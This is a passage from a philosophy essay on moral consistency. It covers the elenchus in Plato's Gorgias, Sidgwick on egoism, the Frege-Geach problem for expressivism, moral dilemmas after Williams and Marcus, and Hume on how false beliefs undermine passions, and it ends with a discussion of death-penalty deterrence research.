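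The belief about buyers may be harder to give up than it looks. The man may say that the animal is already dead and that the supermarket will not order fewer chickens because one customer buys lentils, but this isn't obviously true. Suppose the shop orders chickens in crates of 25, and every 25th sale triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know how near the shop is to reordering has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, so on average each purchase adds one chicken. Real supply chains are less regular, and waste may weaken the effect. The man could also say that he isn't responsible for what farmers do in response to his shopping, but then he will have trouble objecting to people who knowingly buy stolen goods.

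Finally, he can accept that buying the meat is wrong. He then has to change his diet, or go on buying meat while believing that he shouldn't. If he goes on buying it, his beliefs are consistent but, like the councillor with the sofa, he fails to live by them.

Logic also limits how confident he can be in the four beliefs together. Since at least one of them is false, the probabilities he gives to each being false must add up to at least 1. If he is 90 per cent sure of each belief, they add up to only 0.4, so he is too confident overall. If he remains 90 per cent sure of the principle, the facts about farms and the responsibility of buyers, he can be at most 30 per cent sure that buying the meat is permissible. But he could equally stay confident about buying the meat and become less sure of the other beliefs.

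### Socrates against Polus

Socrates argued from his opponents' admissions more than anyone, and he seems to have claimed that he could prove more than their inconsistency. His method was the elenchus, from a Greek word for testing or refutation. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), the respondent first states a thesis that he claims to know because he is wise about the subject. Socrates then questions him until his answers conflict with the thesis.

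In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, the respondent is Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric who envies successful tyrants. Polus says that it is worse to suffer wrong than to do it, meaning worse for the person concerned. But he admits that it is more shameful to do wrong than to suffer it. Socrates builds his argument on this admission:

1. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is either more painful or more harmful.
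3. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing wrong is more harmful than suffering it, and therefore worse.

Polus agrees to each step and ends up with the opposite of what he first said. He could have denied that wrongdoing is shameful. Callicles, who takes over the argument from him, complains that Polus called it shameful only because he was embarrassed to say what he really thought. Polus could also have asked who suffers the harm. People may find wrongdoing shameful because it harms the community, and this would not make it worse for a tyrant who gets away with it. If so, the argument is invalid, because "harmful" means harmful to anyone at one step and harmful to the wrongdoer at another.

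Even if the argument were valid, there would still be what the American scholar Gregory Vlastos called the problem of the elenchus. In Vlastos's account, which *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) summarises, Socrates claims to prove a moral thesis false by a single argument. But Potter explains in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that Socrates derives the contradiction from the thesis together with further admissions he has obtained. He has therefore shown only that the thesis and the admissions cannot all be true, and he still needs some reason to say that Polus's thesis is the false one.

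When people give up a belief to become consistent, it matters which one they give up. Donald Davidson observed in *Plato's Philosopher*, published in the London Review of Books, that some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, though we don't know which, so making them consistent may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it. For example, many Americans once held both that all men are equal and that slavery was permissible. John C. Calhoun, who defended slavery, avoided this conflict by arguing in the Senate in 1848 that the doctrine of equality was false. This made his position more consistent, but hardly anyone today would say that it brought him nearer the truth.

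Vlastos's solution was that Socrates relied on two assumptions. He assumed that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its negation. He also assumed that his own moral beliefs were consistent, since he had tested them in conversation for years and nobody had caught him in a contradiction. Given these assumptions, none of Socrates' moral beliefs is false, because a false one would make his beliefs inconsistent. Polus's thesis contradicts one of Socrates' moral beliefs, so it must be false.

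The solution also explains why Polus would gain nothing by withdrawing an admission. Suppose he decides that wrongdoing is not shameful. If his thesis is false, he will still have other true beliefs that conflict with it, and Socrates can ask about those. The solution also explains why Socrates tells Polus that everyone, Polus included, already believes doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus has just denied this, so the remark would be strange unless Socrates thought the belief followed from other things Polus believes.

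However, it is not clear what justifies Socrates' assumption about other people. It implies that nobody could have a consistent set of false moral beliefs, which is what someone who doubts the power of the method would question. His success in refuting people is some evidence for the assumption, but most of them were Greeks with much the same upbringing as his own. That success tells us little about the opponents who worried Ayer, who were raised with quite different values. The evidence that Socrates' own beliefs are consistent is not strong either. He usually asked the questions, so the conversations tested other people's beliefs more than his.

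Davidson was more sympathetic to the assumption. He held that we cannot understand someone as having beliefs at all unless we take most of them to be true, so a person who removes the contradictions from his beliefs will tend to keep the true ones. But even if most of anyone's beliefs must be true, a man can be right about most things, including much of morality, and still be wrong about whether tyrants should be envied. Socrates needs a guarantee that this particular error conflicts with something else the man believes, and a general presumption of truth doesn't provide one.

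The traditional view of the elenchus is more modest. According to *Socrates and Gregory Vlastos* (1994), a doctoral thesis on the *Gorgias*, scholars before Vlastos generally thought that Socrates was only trying to reveal people's confusions and shake their unquestioning attachment to some moral dogma. Revealing confusion requires no special assumption, and it is still a significant result. Polus claimed to know whether wrongdoing pays. If his beliefs on the subject contradict each other, at least one is false and he can't say which, so he doesn't have the knowledge he claimed.

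### Sidgwick and the egoist

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick hoped to use an opponent's principles to lead them to a new ultimate principle, the utilitarian one, which is a more ambitious aim than exposing confusion. In *Methods of Ethics*, he explained that this raises a puzzle. If he derived the utilitarian principle from other premises, those premises would be the real first principles. And a proof addressed to someone with different principles has to start from them, although the utilitarian means to overrule them in the end.

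Sidgwick's answer, in his 1879 article *The Establishment of Ethical First Principles*, relied on Aristotle's distinction between what comes first logically and what comes first in a particular person's mind. A principle may need no support from any other proposition, yet a person may come to see that it is true only by starting from something he already believes. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010) reports Sidgwick's example of someone who believes that we should avoid causing pain to rational beings. An arguer asks her why it should matter whether a being is rational, since pain is bad whoever feels it. If the believer is persuaded, she will accept the wider principle that all pain is to be avoided and regard her original belief as one consequence of it.

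Skelton interprets this as an ad hominem argument, and thinks that for Sidgwick the starting belief leads a person to the principle without justifying it. The narrower principle does not entail the wider one, so the arguer also needs the premise that pain is bad simply because of how it feels. A person who thinks that pain is bad because it interferes with rational plans can reject this premise, and so resist the argument, without contradicting herself.

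Sidgwick used an argument of the same kind against the egoist, who thinks that he ought to pursue his own greatest happiness above everything else. Suppose the egoist says that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe" as well as for him. Sidgwick asks why the egoist's happiness should be a more important part of what is good than the equal happiness of anyone else. Nothing singles him out from that point of view, so if he thinks that a reasonable person should aim at what is good, he should aim at everyone's happiness.

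Sidgwick saw that this works only on an egoist who makes the claim about the universe. An egoist who says merely that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end has made no claim that the utilitarian can argue from. Sidgwick thought that nobody could prove to such a man that the difference between his own happiness and another person's was not all-important for him. The utilitarian can only point out how treating other people well will add to his own happiness. But this gives him no reason to treat them well when it won't, so it cannot make him a utilitarian.

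Consistency limits what the careful egoist can say to other people and what he can resent. If he falls into a canal, he would like passers-by to pull him out, and he can offer them money. But he can't tell them that they ought to rescue him because his life matters, since that would make his happiness a reason for other people to act, which is the concession Sidgwick's argument needs. He also can't consistently resent them for walking past if doing so suits them better. Many people who call themselves egoists would find this hard to accept, so Sidgwick's argument has some force against them.

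Moore thought that Sidgwick had conceded too much. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he called it absurd to conclude that egoism is rational, and complained that Sidgwick never defined phrases such as "the ultimate rational end for himself". According to Moore, a thing cannot be good privately. If my happiness is good, it is simply good, and everyone else has as much reason to promote it as I have. If this is right, the careful egoist cannot escape the argument, because he cannot call his happiness good without making the claim about the universe.

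But the egoist can explain what he means without using the word "good". He can say that each person has most reason to pursue his own happiness, just as each of two bidders at an auction may have reason to try to win the same clock. Neither bidder has to believe that his winning would be good for the world, and both can have these reasons without contradiction, even though only one can win. Moore may think there are no ultimate reasons of this kind, but he needs an argument for that, and the claim that goodness cannot be private does not provide one.

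Sidgwick mentioned another challenge to the egoist, though he did not press it. The egoist asks why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's. A critic can equally ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. Sidgwick thought this question especially awkward for those who agreed with Hume that the self is only a series of connected experiences. If there is no permanent self, it is unclear why one part of the series should care more about later parts of the same series than about anyone else's experiences.

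An egoist who accepts Hume's account of the self has to explain why he saves for his old age. He could stop caring about his future, which would be consistent but would horrify most egoists. Or he could reject Hume's account and hold that the boundary between one person and another is more basic than the boundary between today and tomorrow.

Sidgwick himself believed in that boundary. In the book's last chapter, he wrote that it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he did not see how anyone could prove that it was irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at. He agreed with the egoist that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness, but he also found it self-evident that we should aim at the happiness of all. When a critic suggested that the second principle refuted egoism, Sidgwick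 replied in *Mr. Barratt on "The Suppression of Egoism"* (1877) that it contradicted egoism without refuting it.

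## How can moral views be inconsistent if they are neither true nor false?

When Sidgwick told Barratt that one principle contradicted another, he meant that the two could not both be true. The man who bought factory-farmed meat was inconsistent in the same sense, because his four beliefs could not all be true. But a non-cognitivist thinks that only one of the four, the belief about what happens on farms, can be true or false. To call the man inconsistent, the non-cognitivist has to say what else is wrong with holding all four.

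Showing that the man's attitudes conflict does not show that he has reasoned badly. Someone who wants a second slice of cake and also wants to lose weight cannot satisfy both desires, but he has made no error in reasoning and only has to choose between them. If moral attitudes never conflict more seriously than this, an arguer who exposes a conflict has found nothing that his opponent must correct.

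The usual definition of validity does not help the non-cognitivist either. If moral sentences are never true, no argument with a moral premise can have true premises and a false conclusion, so even "Lying is wrong, so the moon is made of cheese" counts as valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* calls the general difficulty Jorgensen's dilemma. People infer norms from other norms, yet philosophers typically take inference to involve sentences with truth values.

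### The Frege-Geach problem

In the 1960s Geach and Searle independently raised a more precise objection. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, explains that the name comes from Geach's appeal to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. The usual example is an argument like this:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
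2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid. An emotivist can say that anyone who asserts premise 2 expresses disapproval of lying. But a con man who sees nothing wrong with lying may accept premise 1, because he thinks that people who object to lying ought to object to this too. He expresses no disapproval of lying when he asserts premise 1. If the meaning of "wrong" is the disapproval that speakers use it to express, the word must mean something different after "if" in premise 1 than it does in premise 2.

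An argument fails if a word changes its meaning halfway through. "If Tom is at the bank, his feet are wet; Tom is at the bank; so his feet are wet" fails if "bank" means a riverbank in the first premise and a place that holds money in the second. The emotivist seems committed to saying that the argument about the little brother fails for the same reason.

Geach's main target was the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who had said that to call something good is to commend it. Schroeder explains that Geach found the same problem in questions and denials. Someone who asks "Is this good?" is not commending anything, yet "This is good" answers the question and contradicts "This is not good". Geach argued that we can explain these relations only if "good" means the same in all three sentences.

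Searle had to take more care, because he himself explained the word "promise" by the act of promising. On Schroeder's reading, Searle thought that "I don't promise to come" means that the speaker is not promising, but that "This isn't good" does not mean that the speaker is not commending.

The problem matters for testing moral views. A critic draws an unacceptable consequence from a principle by saying "If your principle is right, then so is this", usually about a principle he rejects. Unless non-cognitivists can explain what moral words mean after "if", they cannot explain why this argument should put any pressure on someone who holds the principle.

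### Commands that nobody can obey

Hare had already partly answered Geach in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He noticed that commands have something like logical relations. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" combines with "It is raining" much as "If it is raining, you will take an umbrella" does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, Hare therefore divided the meaning of a sentence into two parts: the phrastic, which represents a state of affairs, such as your taking an umbrella, and the neustic, which indicates whether the speaker is asserting it, prescribing it or doing something else with it. He hoped to place words such as "and" and "not" in the phrastic, so that one logic would serve for both statements and commands. He added a rule that no command follows from premises without one, which is close to Hume's point about "is"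 and "ought".

On this view, two commands can be inconsistent even though neither is true or false. "Shut the door" and "Don't shut the door" are inconsistent because nobody can obey both. Hare thought that moral judgements, like commands, are prescriptive. A person with inconsistent moral views would then be like someone who gives orders that cannot all be obeyed.

Some philosophers have doubted that commands have a logic. "You will post the letter" implies that you will post it or burn it, but someone who is told to post a letter has not been told to post it or burn it. A more serious difficulty for Hare is that a command makes no sense after "if". We can say "If lying is wrong, I owe her an apology", but not "If don't lie, I owe her an apology". The comparison with commands therefore fails for "if" sentences, on which Geach bases his objection.

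Hare replied to Searle in 1970 with a different argument, that everyone, not only non-cognitivists, has to explain how words work in complex sentences. "This is green" and "This is not green" are true in different circumstances, but nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. "Green" makes the same contribution to both sentences, and "not" determines how that contribution affects the meaning of the whole. A non-cognitivist can say that "good" likewise makes the same contribution to the acts that speakers perform with "This is good" and "This is not good".

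Schroeder thinks this answers the original charge of equivocation, as long as Hare assigns each sentence the speech act it is suited for, whether or not a speaker performs that act on a given occasion. But most of the explanation is still missing, because Hare has to say what "not" does to an act of commending. Schroeder points out that if "not" turned every speech act into a promise to marry before July, the meaning of "This is not good" would still depend on its parts, but that rule would not explain why the sentence contradicts "This is good".

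### Attitudes towards attitudes

Many later non-cognitivists are expressivists, who explain what a moral sentence means by describing the state of mind it expresses. One of them, the British philosopher Simon Blackburn, proposed in 1984 that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. Someone who says "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" approves of people whose disapproval of lying leads them to disapprove of getting a little brother to lie or, put negatively, disapproves of condemning lying without condemning the other.

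This explains how the con man can accept the conditional, since he can disapprove of that combination of attitudes without disapproving of lying. It also explains the pressure on someone who accepts both premises. If he disapproves of lying but not of getting his brother to lie, he has the combination he condemns. Blackburn wrote that such a man has a "fractured sensibility". He can repair it by accepting the conclusion or giving up a premise, the options a valid argument should leave him.

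Several critics replied that Blackburn had described a moral fault, not a logical one. Mark van Roojen made the charge precise in 1996 with an argument that can be put this way. Suppose a mother thinks her son was wrong to get a tattoo. His sister has one too, and the mother thinks it would be wrong to disapprove of his without disapproving of hers, because children suffer when parents have favourites. It does not follow that the sister was wrong to get her tattoo. If the mother still thinks that it was all right, she is unfair by her own standards but has not contradicted herself.

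On Blackburn's account, though, "It is wrong to disapprove of his tattoo but not hers" expresses the same attitude as "If his tattoo was wrong, so was hers". So if the argument with the conditional is valid, the argument about favouritism should be too, but it isn't. The mother is at fault in the same way as the councillor who dumps his sofa in the river, because both fail to live up to a standard they accept.

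According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expressivists could reply that a sentence may express an attitude in the everyday sense without having that attitude as its meaning, so two sentences that express the same attitude in conversation need not have the same logic. But this only postpones the difficulty. Blackburn still needs attitudes that clash much as believing that it is raining clashes with believing that it is not, and disapproving of oneself does not involve that kind of clash.

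### Facts and norms together

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard tried to explain how moral judgements can be inconsistent by starting from a standard account of belief, on which to believe something is to rule out possibilities. Someone who believes that Ben lied rules out every way the world might be in which Ben told the truth. In 1990 Gibbard extended this account to moral judgements by pairing each way the world might be with each complete set of norms. A complete set settles whether each kind of act is required, permitted or forbidden. A moral judgement rules out some of these pairs.

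For example, suppose the only factual question is whether Ben lied, and the only moral question is whether lying is wrong. This gives four pairs of answers, and the table shows which judgements are compatible with each pair.

| Pair | "Ben lied" | "Lying is wrong" | "If lying is wrong, Ben did wrong" | "Ben did wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben lied; the norms forbid lying | yes | yes | yes | yes |
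| Ben lied; the norms permit lying | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ben told the truth; the norms forbid lying | no | yes | no | no |
| Ben told the truth; the norms permit lying | no | no | yes | no |

The con man can accept the conditional and keep the two pairs on which lying is permitted, so he need not disapprove of lying. Someone who accepts both the conditional and "Lying is wrong" is left with only the top row, where Ben did wrong. If they also deny that Ben did wrong, they rule out that row too and have no pairs left. For Gibbard, judgements are inconsistent when together they rule out every pair. This definition applies equally to factual judgements, moral judgements and mixtures of the two, and it does not refer to the truth of moral judgements.

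But a cognitivist can use the same table. Someone who thinks there are moral facts, but is unsure what they are, could treat the sets of norms as rival hypotheses about them. Ruling out a set would then simply be forming a belief. The table describes how moral judgements ought to fit together, but it doesn't explain why attitudes in particular should fit together that way.

Gibbard's explanation drew on Stevenson's observation that beliefs are not the only states of mind that conflict. Someone who intends to spend all of August in Leeds and also intends to spend it in Rome has made a mistake, but someone who merely wants to be in both places has not. In a later book Gibbard replaced norms with plans. If moral attitudes are more like intentions than desires, we should expect that they have to be consistent. This seems to be the most promising idea in the debate, but it has difficulty with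 the word "not".

### Thinking that something is not wrong

The simplest inconsistency in morals is between "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong". To explain it, an expressivist has to say what attitude the denial expresses. Nicholas Unwin showed around the turn of the century why this is hard. There are three places to put a "not" in "Clara thinks that lying is wrong":

- Clara does not think that lying is wrong.
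- Clara thinks that lying is not wrong.
- Clara thinks that not lying is wrong.

If thinking that lying is wrong is just disapproving of lying, there are only two places to put a "not" in "Clara disapproves of lying". Clara may not disapprove of lying, or she may disapprove of not lying. Neither amounts to thinking that lying is not wrong. A baby doesn't disapprove of lying but has no opinion about it, and someone who disapproves of not lying thinks that people have a duty to lie.

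An expressivist might hope that "Lying is not wrong" expresses disapproval of something other than lying, and that this conflicts with disapproval of lying as one intention conflicts with another. Schroeder gives a short proof that this can't work. Most people think whistling is neither required nor wrong. Suppose "Whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some *x*. To conflict with disapproval of whistling in this way, *x* must be incompatible with whistling. Suppose "Not whistling is not wrong" likewise expresses disapproval of some *y*, which must be incompatible with not whistling. Then anyone who does *x* is not whistling, and anyone who does *y* is whistling, so nobody can do both. Disapproving of both would therefore be inconsistent, and everyone who thinks whistling is optional would be contradicting themselves.

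Blackburn, Gibbard and others have responded by adding a new attitude, called tolerance. To think that lying is not wrong is to tolerate it, and tolerating an act conflicts with disapproving of it. But expressivists have so far only asserted this conflict, not explained it. Two beliefs conflict because they are the same attitude to contents that cannot both hold, whereas disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes to the same content. One extra attitude is also not enough, because the same problem arises for the thought that lying and stealing are both wrong, for the thought that lying *was* wrong in some past case, and for combinations of these. Schroeder estimates that the theory soon needs thousands of attitudes. Its defenders say that everybody has to take some conflicts between states of mind for granted. But a cognitivist needs only one assumption to cover every sentence, which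 is that beliefs with incompatible contents conflict.

In his book *Being For* (2008), Schroeder worked out the best solution he could find on the expressivist's behalf. He supposed that there is one basic attitude, being for something, and that to think lying wrong is to be for blaming people for lying. This provides the missing place for a "not":

- Clara is not for blaming people for lying.
- Clara is for not blaming people for lying.
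- Clara is for blaming people for not lying.

Someone who thinks lying is wrong is for blaming people who lie, and someone who thinks it is not wrong is for not blaming them. Holding both views is inconsistent because they are the same attitude, being for, toward two things that nobody can do together. Thinking that whistling is optional is consistent, because it means being for not blaming people who whistle and for not blaming people who don't, and a person can do both.

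This solution runs into difficulty when a sentence mixes moral and factual claims. "Lying is wrong or grass is green" makes sense, and "or" presumably means in it what it means everywhere else. If there is only one basic attitude, ordinary beliefs must also be forms of being for. Schroeder suggested that to believe that a bridge is safe is to be for proceeding as if it were safe. Negation is then a problem again, because a walker who has no idea whether the bridge is safe may be for not proceeding as if it were, without believing it to be unsafe. Schroeder therefore gave every belief two contents. To believe that the bridge is safe is to be for proceeding as if it is safe and for not proceeding as if it is unsafe. He then had to give moral judgements two contents as well. Non-cognitivists started from the idea that moral judgements are quite unlike factual ones, but would now have to rebuild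 the theory of factual belief to accommodate morals. Schroeder himself doubted that the approach could handle tenses or words like "must" and "every", and most expressivists have declined to adopt it.

Other philosophers explain the inconsistency by saying that moral sentences have a factual component in their meaning. On one hybrid theory, "wrong" stands for whatever property the speaker disapproves of and also expresses his disapproval. If he disapproves of all and only unkind acts, his sentence "Lying is wrong" states that lying is unkind, and ordinary logic applies to that statement. But a speaker whose attitudes change during an argument would then be using the word in two senses. The theory also faces Moore's objection to subjectivism, since two people with different attitudes could argue about thrift and both say something true because they were talking about different properties.

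### Two promises for noon

People also call a moral view inconsistent when someone cannot do everything it requires, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "wrong". Suppose Anna promised to meet her friend at noon, then absent-mindedly promised to meet her brother at noon on the other side of town. She believes that people ought to keep their promises, but she cannot keep both. A critic may tell her that her principle contradicts itself.

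In his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, quotes his example of a man whose principles really are inconsistent. The man thinks he has a duty to avoid all blood sports and a duty to hunt foxes. Nobody could act on both principles in any conceivable world, whereas Anna's two obligations conflict only because of the time and the distance. Williams thought all the interesting moral conflicts were like hers.

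Williams extended this even to conflicts that look like contradictions. A seer tells Agamemnon that he must sacrifice his daughter to a goddess who is holding up his expedition against Troy. It seems that as commander he ought to kill his daughter, and as her father he ought not to. Williams redescribed this as a conflict between a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill his daughter. These duties are compatible in themselves, since Agamemnon could have fulfilled both if the goddess had let the fleet sail.

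In 1980 the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus turned a similar thought into a definition. She proposed that a set of moral principles is consistent if people can obey all of them in some possible world. Anna's principle is consistent, because in some possible world her brother asked to meet at three o'clock and she kept both promises. The foxhunter's principles are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the principle that a mother ought to save her children in connection with Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children he will kill. That principle is consistent by Marcus's definition, because the conflict comes from the guard rather than the principle.

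Marcus's definition counts too many sets of rules as consistent. The rules "Anyone who finds a wallet must return it" and "Anyone who finds a wallet must keep it" are surely inconsistent, yet people could obey both in a world where nobody ever found a wallet. A better version would require a world in which the rules apply to someone who can still obey them all. Anna's case passes this stricter test too, since in the world with the three o'clock meeting she has made two promises and keeps both.

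A critic might still try to derive a contradiction from Anna's situation:

1. Anna ought to meet her friend at noon.
2. Anna ought to meet her brother at noon.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both, so she ought to meet both.
5. Nobody ought to do what she cannot do, so it is not the case that she ought to meet both.

Step 4 uses a rule called agglomeration, and step 5 uses "ought implies can". According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, most philosophers who believe in genuine dilemmas keep "ought implies can" and reject agglomeration. Williams did too, saying that nobody in Anna's position thinks she ought to do both things, only that she ought to do each. Ross would avoid the contradiction earlier in the argument, by saying that she has two *prima facie* duties and ought, all things considered, to fulfil only the weightier one.

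Beirlaen objects that we can't give up agglomeration entirely. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and, being a pacifist, he ought not to fight. Everyone would conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but the standard derivation first combines his two obligations into one. Beirlaen proposes that we may combine obligations whenever we can fulfil them together. This allows the conclusion about Smith, who can refuse to fight and still serve, and blocks step 4 for Anna. The restriction looks a little ad hoc, but it fits how people reason, since we add up our obligations for the day until we notice that they clash.

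So an arguer who finds a case in which someone's principles conflict has shown only that their holder needs some way to choose between them, or must admit that Anna will fail in an obligation whatever she does. The principles may still be consistent, but that admission may help the arguer. If Anna also believes that breaking a promise is always wrong, and that nobody can get into a position where every option is wrong, her views are inconsistent with what she knows about noon.

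A non-cognitivist can use Marcus's definition because it concerns whether principles can be obeyed, not whether they are true. But it applies only to principles that demand something. "Lying is wrong" contradicts "Lying is not wrong", yet a man who never lies obeys the first and cannot disobey the second, because it demands nothing. Marcus's proposal can show an emotivist what is wrong with the foxhunter's position, but it does not solve Unwin's problem about "not".

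### What cognitivists gain

A cognitivist can explain all of this more easily. If moral judgements are beliefs, they are inconsistent when they can't all be true, "if" and "not" work as they do in any other sentence, and nobody needs a special theory of attitudes. The cognitivist can also say why inconsistency is a fault, since a person with inconsistent beliefs must be wrong about something. Non-cognitivists have spent half a century trying to match these advantages.

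It doesn't make the test of inconsistency any more powerful in practice. The butcher and the vegetarian can still draw opposite conclusions from the same four beliefs, whatever those beliefs consist in. Williams also thought that comparing moral conflicts with conflicts between factual beliefs could mislead us. In another essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* summarises, he argued that rationality requires us to think that conflicts between factual beliefs can ultimately be eliminated, but doesn't require us to think the same of ethical conflicts. If Anna is unsure whether her train leaves at noon or at one, and learns that it leaves at one, she can drop the idea that it leaves at noon entirely, but if she decides to meet her brother instead of her friend, she still owes her friend an apology.

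A cognitivist can accept this by saying that Anna has both obligations. "I ought to meet my friend" and "I ought to meet my brother" are then both true, and both remain true whichever she chooses. On this account, her apology is evidence that she had two obligations and fulfilled one, not that obligations are attitudes.

### Was Ayer entitled to his own test?

In 1936 Ayer said that someone who condemns a type of act must, to be consistent, condemn each instance of it. He did not explain what "consistent" meant, although he had denied earlier in the same chapter that moral judgements can contradict one another.

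Ayer's own theory of truth gives him little help in explaining how moral judgements can be inconsistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Ayer held that the words "is true" add nothing to a sentence, so that to call a claim true is merely to assert it. On such a theory, anyone who condemns theft could add "and that's true" without claiming anything more, and two moral judgements could be inconsistent in the ordinary sense that they cannot both be true. But Ayer could not use the theory this way, because he denied that moral utterances are assertions. Even without that denial, it would not have helped him much, as an example from the philosopher James Dreier shows. Dreier imagined a community that first says "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention and later says "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the grammar of a statement, and people could call it true,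 but we still have no idea what someone would mean by "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about".

Ayer has a better defence in his view that moral attitudes are directed at classes of acts. Suppose a man says that he disapproves of all theft but finds that he does not disapprove when his daughter steals a coat. If disapproving of all theft just means being disposed to disapprove of each theft, then his belief about his own attitude was false in the ordinary way, and Ayer could point this out without any logic of attitudes. But correcting that belief would not show that the man's moral views were inconsistent.

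If the man's attitude to theft is more like a policy, as Ayer suggested in 1973, he can keep the policy and still fail to apply it to his daughter. That is a fault in his moral outlook, much like the fault in a man who intends always to pay his debts but makes an exception for one of them. This view is close to Gibbard's later comparison with plans, and it is probably enough for the simple argument Ayer described. It would not cover an opponent who says that the daughter's theft was *not* wrong, because Ayer had no account of what such a denial expresses.

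In practice, Ayer could often have argued without an account of how moral views can be inconsistent. Most people take their moral judgements to be true or false, and an emotivist can argue from that assumption without sharing it. If two of their judgements contradict each other, they have to give something up by their own standards. Only a fellow emotivist could reply that he condemned all theft but did not think this theft was wrong, and that by Ayer's account he had contradicted nobody, including himself.

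## When does a false fact or a faulty inference undermine a moral view?

Correcting a factual mistake avoids these difficulties about attitudes. A false belief is false whatever moral judgements are, so cognitivists and emotivists can agree about what has gone wrong. Hume thought reason could criticise a passion only for involving a false belief. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, he argued that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on belief in something that does not exist, or it may lead us to choose means that won't achieve our end because we are mistaken about causes and effects.

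Suppose some villagers hate their baker for putting chalk in the flour, but the flour contains no chalk. Their hatred is unreasonable in Hume's first sense. Now suppose the flour does contain chalk, but the miller puts it there. If the villagers burn down the bakery to get purer bread, they are unreasonable in Hume's second sense.

Hume held that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion that isn't based on a false belief and doesn't lead someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. He said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone who has that preference and knows exactly what the end of the world would involve has made no mistake that argument could correct.

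Even in the two cases he allowed, Hume thought that strictly speaking the judgement was unreasonable and the passion was not. In his view, a passion does not represent anything, and being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. This is hard to believe, because the villagers' anger with the baker is about the chalk, while a person's height is not about anything. But whether Hume is right makes little difference in an argument with the villagers, which has to start with what is in the flour either way.

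It matters more whether Hume was right that our passions yield "without any opposition" the moment we see that a supposition is false. In his example, he longs for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and stops when someone convinces him that it doesn't. But fruit is an easy case. A villager who has shunned the baker for ten years because he thought the flour was impure may dislike him just as much after learning that it is pure, and may find a new reason to, such as the price of his rolls.

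### What a correction removes

People often defend capital punishment as a deterrent. One version of the argument is:

1. If a punishment for murder prevents more murders than any alternative, the state ought to use it.
2. Capital punishment prevents more murders than any alternative.
3. So the state ought to use capital punishment.

The conclusion is a derived judgement, so if the factual belief in premise 2 is false, the supporter loses this reason for her view, though the view may still be right. An abolitionist makes a faulty inference if he reasons that capital punishment doesn't deter, so the state ought not to use it, because the principle in premise 1 covers only punishments that prevent the most murders. The supporter may also think that murderers deserve to die, and homicide statistics have no bearing on that.

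The correction matters more if her principle contains the words "only if". Suppose she holds that the state may kill a prisoner only if this saves innocent lives. If executions save nobody, her principle implies that the state may not carry them out, so she has to oppose executions or change her principle. Many people who appeal to deterrence have probably never decided which of these principles they hold, so the question is worth asking before looking up figures.

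The correction does not refute either principle, just as it did not refute the Liberals' utilitarianism. Someone who still believes that the state ought to use the most effective deterrent will support executions again if there is better evidence that they deter best, and ought to support public flogging if that deters even better.

### What the deterrence studies found

Researchers have not settled whether executions deter homicide. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), a report by the National Research Council, a scientific body that advises the US government, reviewed more than three decades of American research done since the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976. Some studies had concluded that executions save large numbers of lives, others that they increase homicides, and others that they have no effect. The Council judged that the research was "not informative" about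 which of these is true and should not influence policy.

None of the studies accounted for the severity of prison sentences, although the relevant question is whether execution deters people more than a long prison sentence does. A state that executes many murderers may also keep the others in prison for longer, and those longer sentences might explain a fall in homicides.

Researchers also did not know what potential murderers believed about the death penalty, and a punishment can deter people only through their beliefs about it. Many assumed that potential murderers respond to the real risk of execution, but there are several ways to calculate that risk. If a state has 400 murders, 200 convictions and 20 death sentences, and carries out 3 of those sentences, the risk is 15 per cent for someone on death row (also the national figure for people sentenced to death since 1976), 1.5 per cent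 for someone convicted of murder and 0.75 per cent for someone about to commit one. The Council found that the results of studies depended heavily on which measure researchers used, and that there was no logical basis for choosing between them. Other studies tested whether homicides changed when the number of executions departed from its trend, but did not explain why a potential murderer would know the trend.

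Even with better data, nobody could observe how many murders a state would have had under a different law. Researchers have to estimate that number using assumptions, for example that criminals in every state respond to punishment in the same way.

The Council added that a lack of evidence is not evidence for or against deterrence, which people on both sides tend to forget. The Death Penalty Information Center often criticises how American states use the penalty. Its *What to Know Deterrence and the Death Penalty* claims in a heading that studies consistently debunk the idea that executions deter homicide. But the first study it cites is the Council's review, which found fault with the research on both sides and did not conclude that executions fail to deter.

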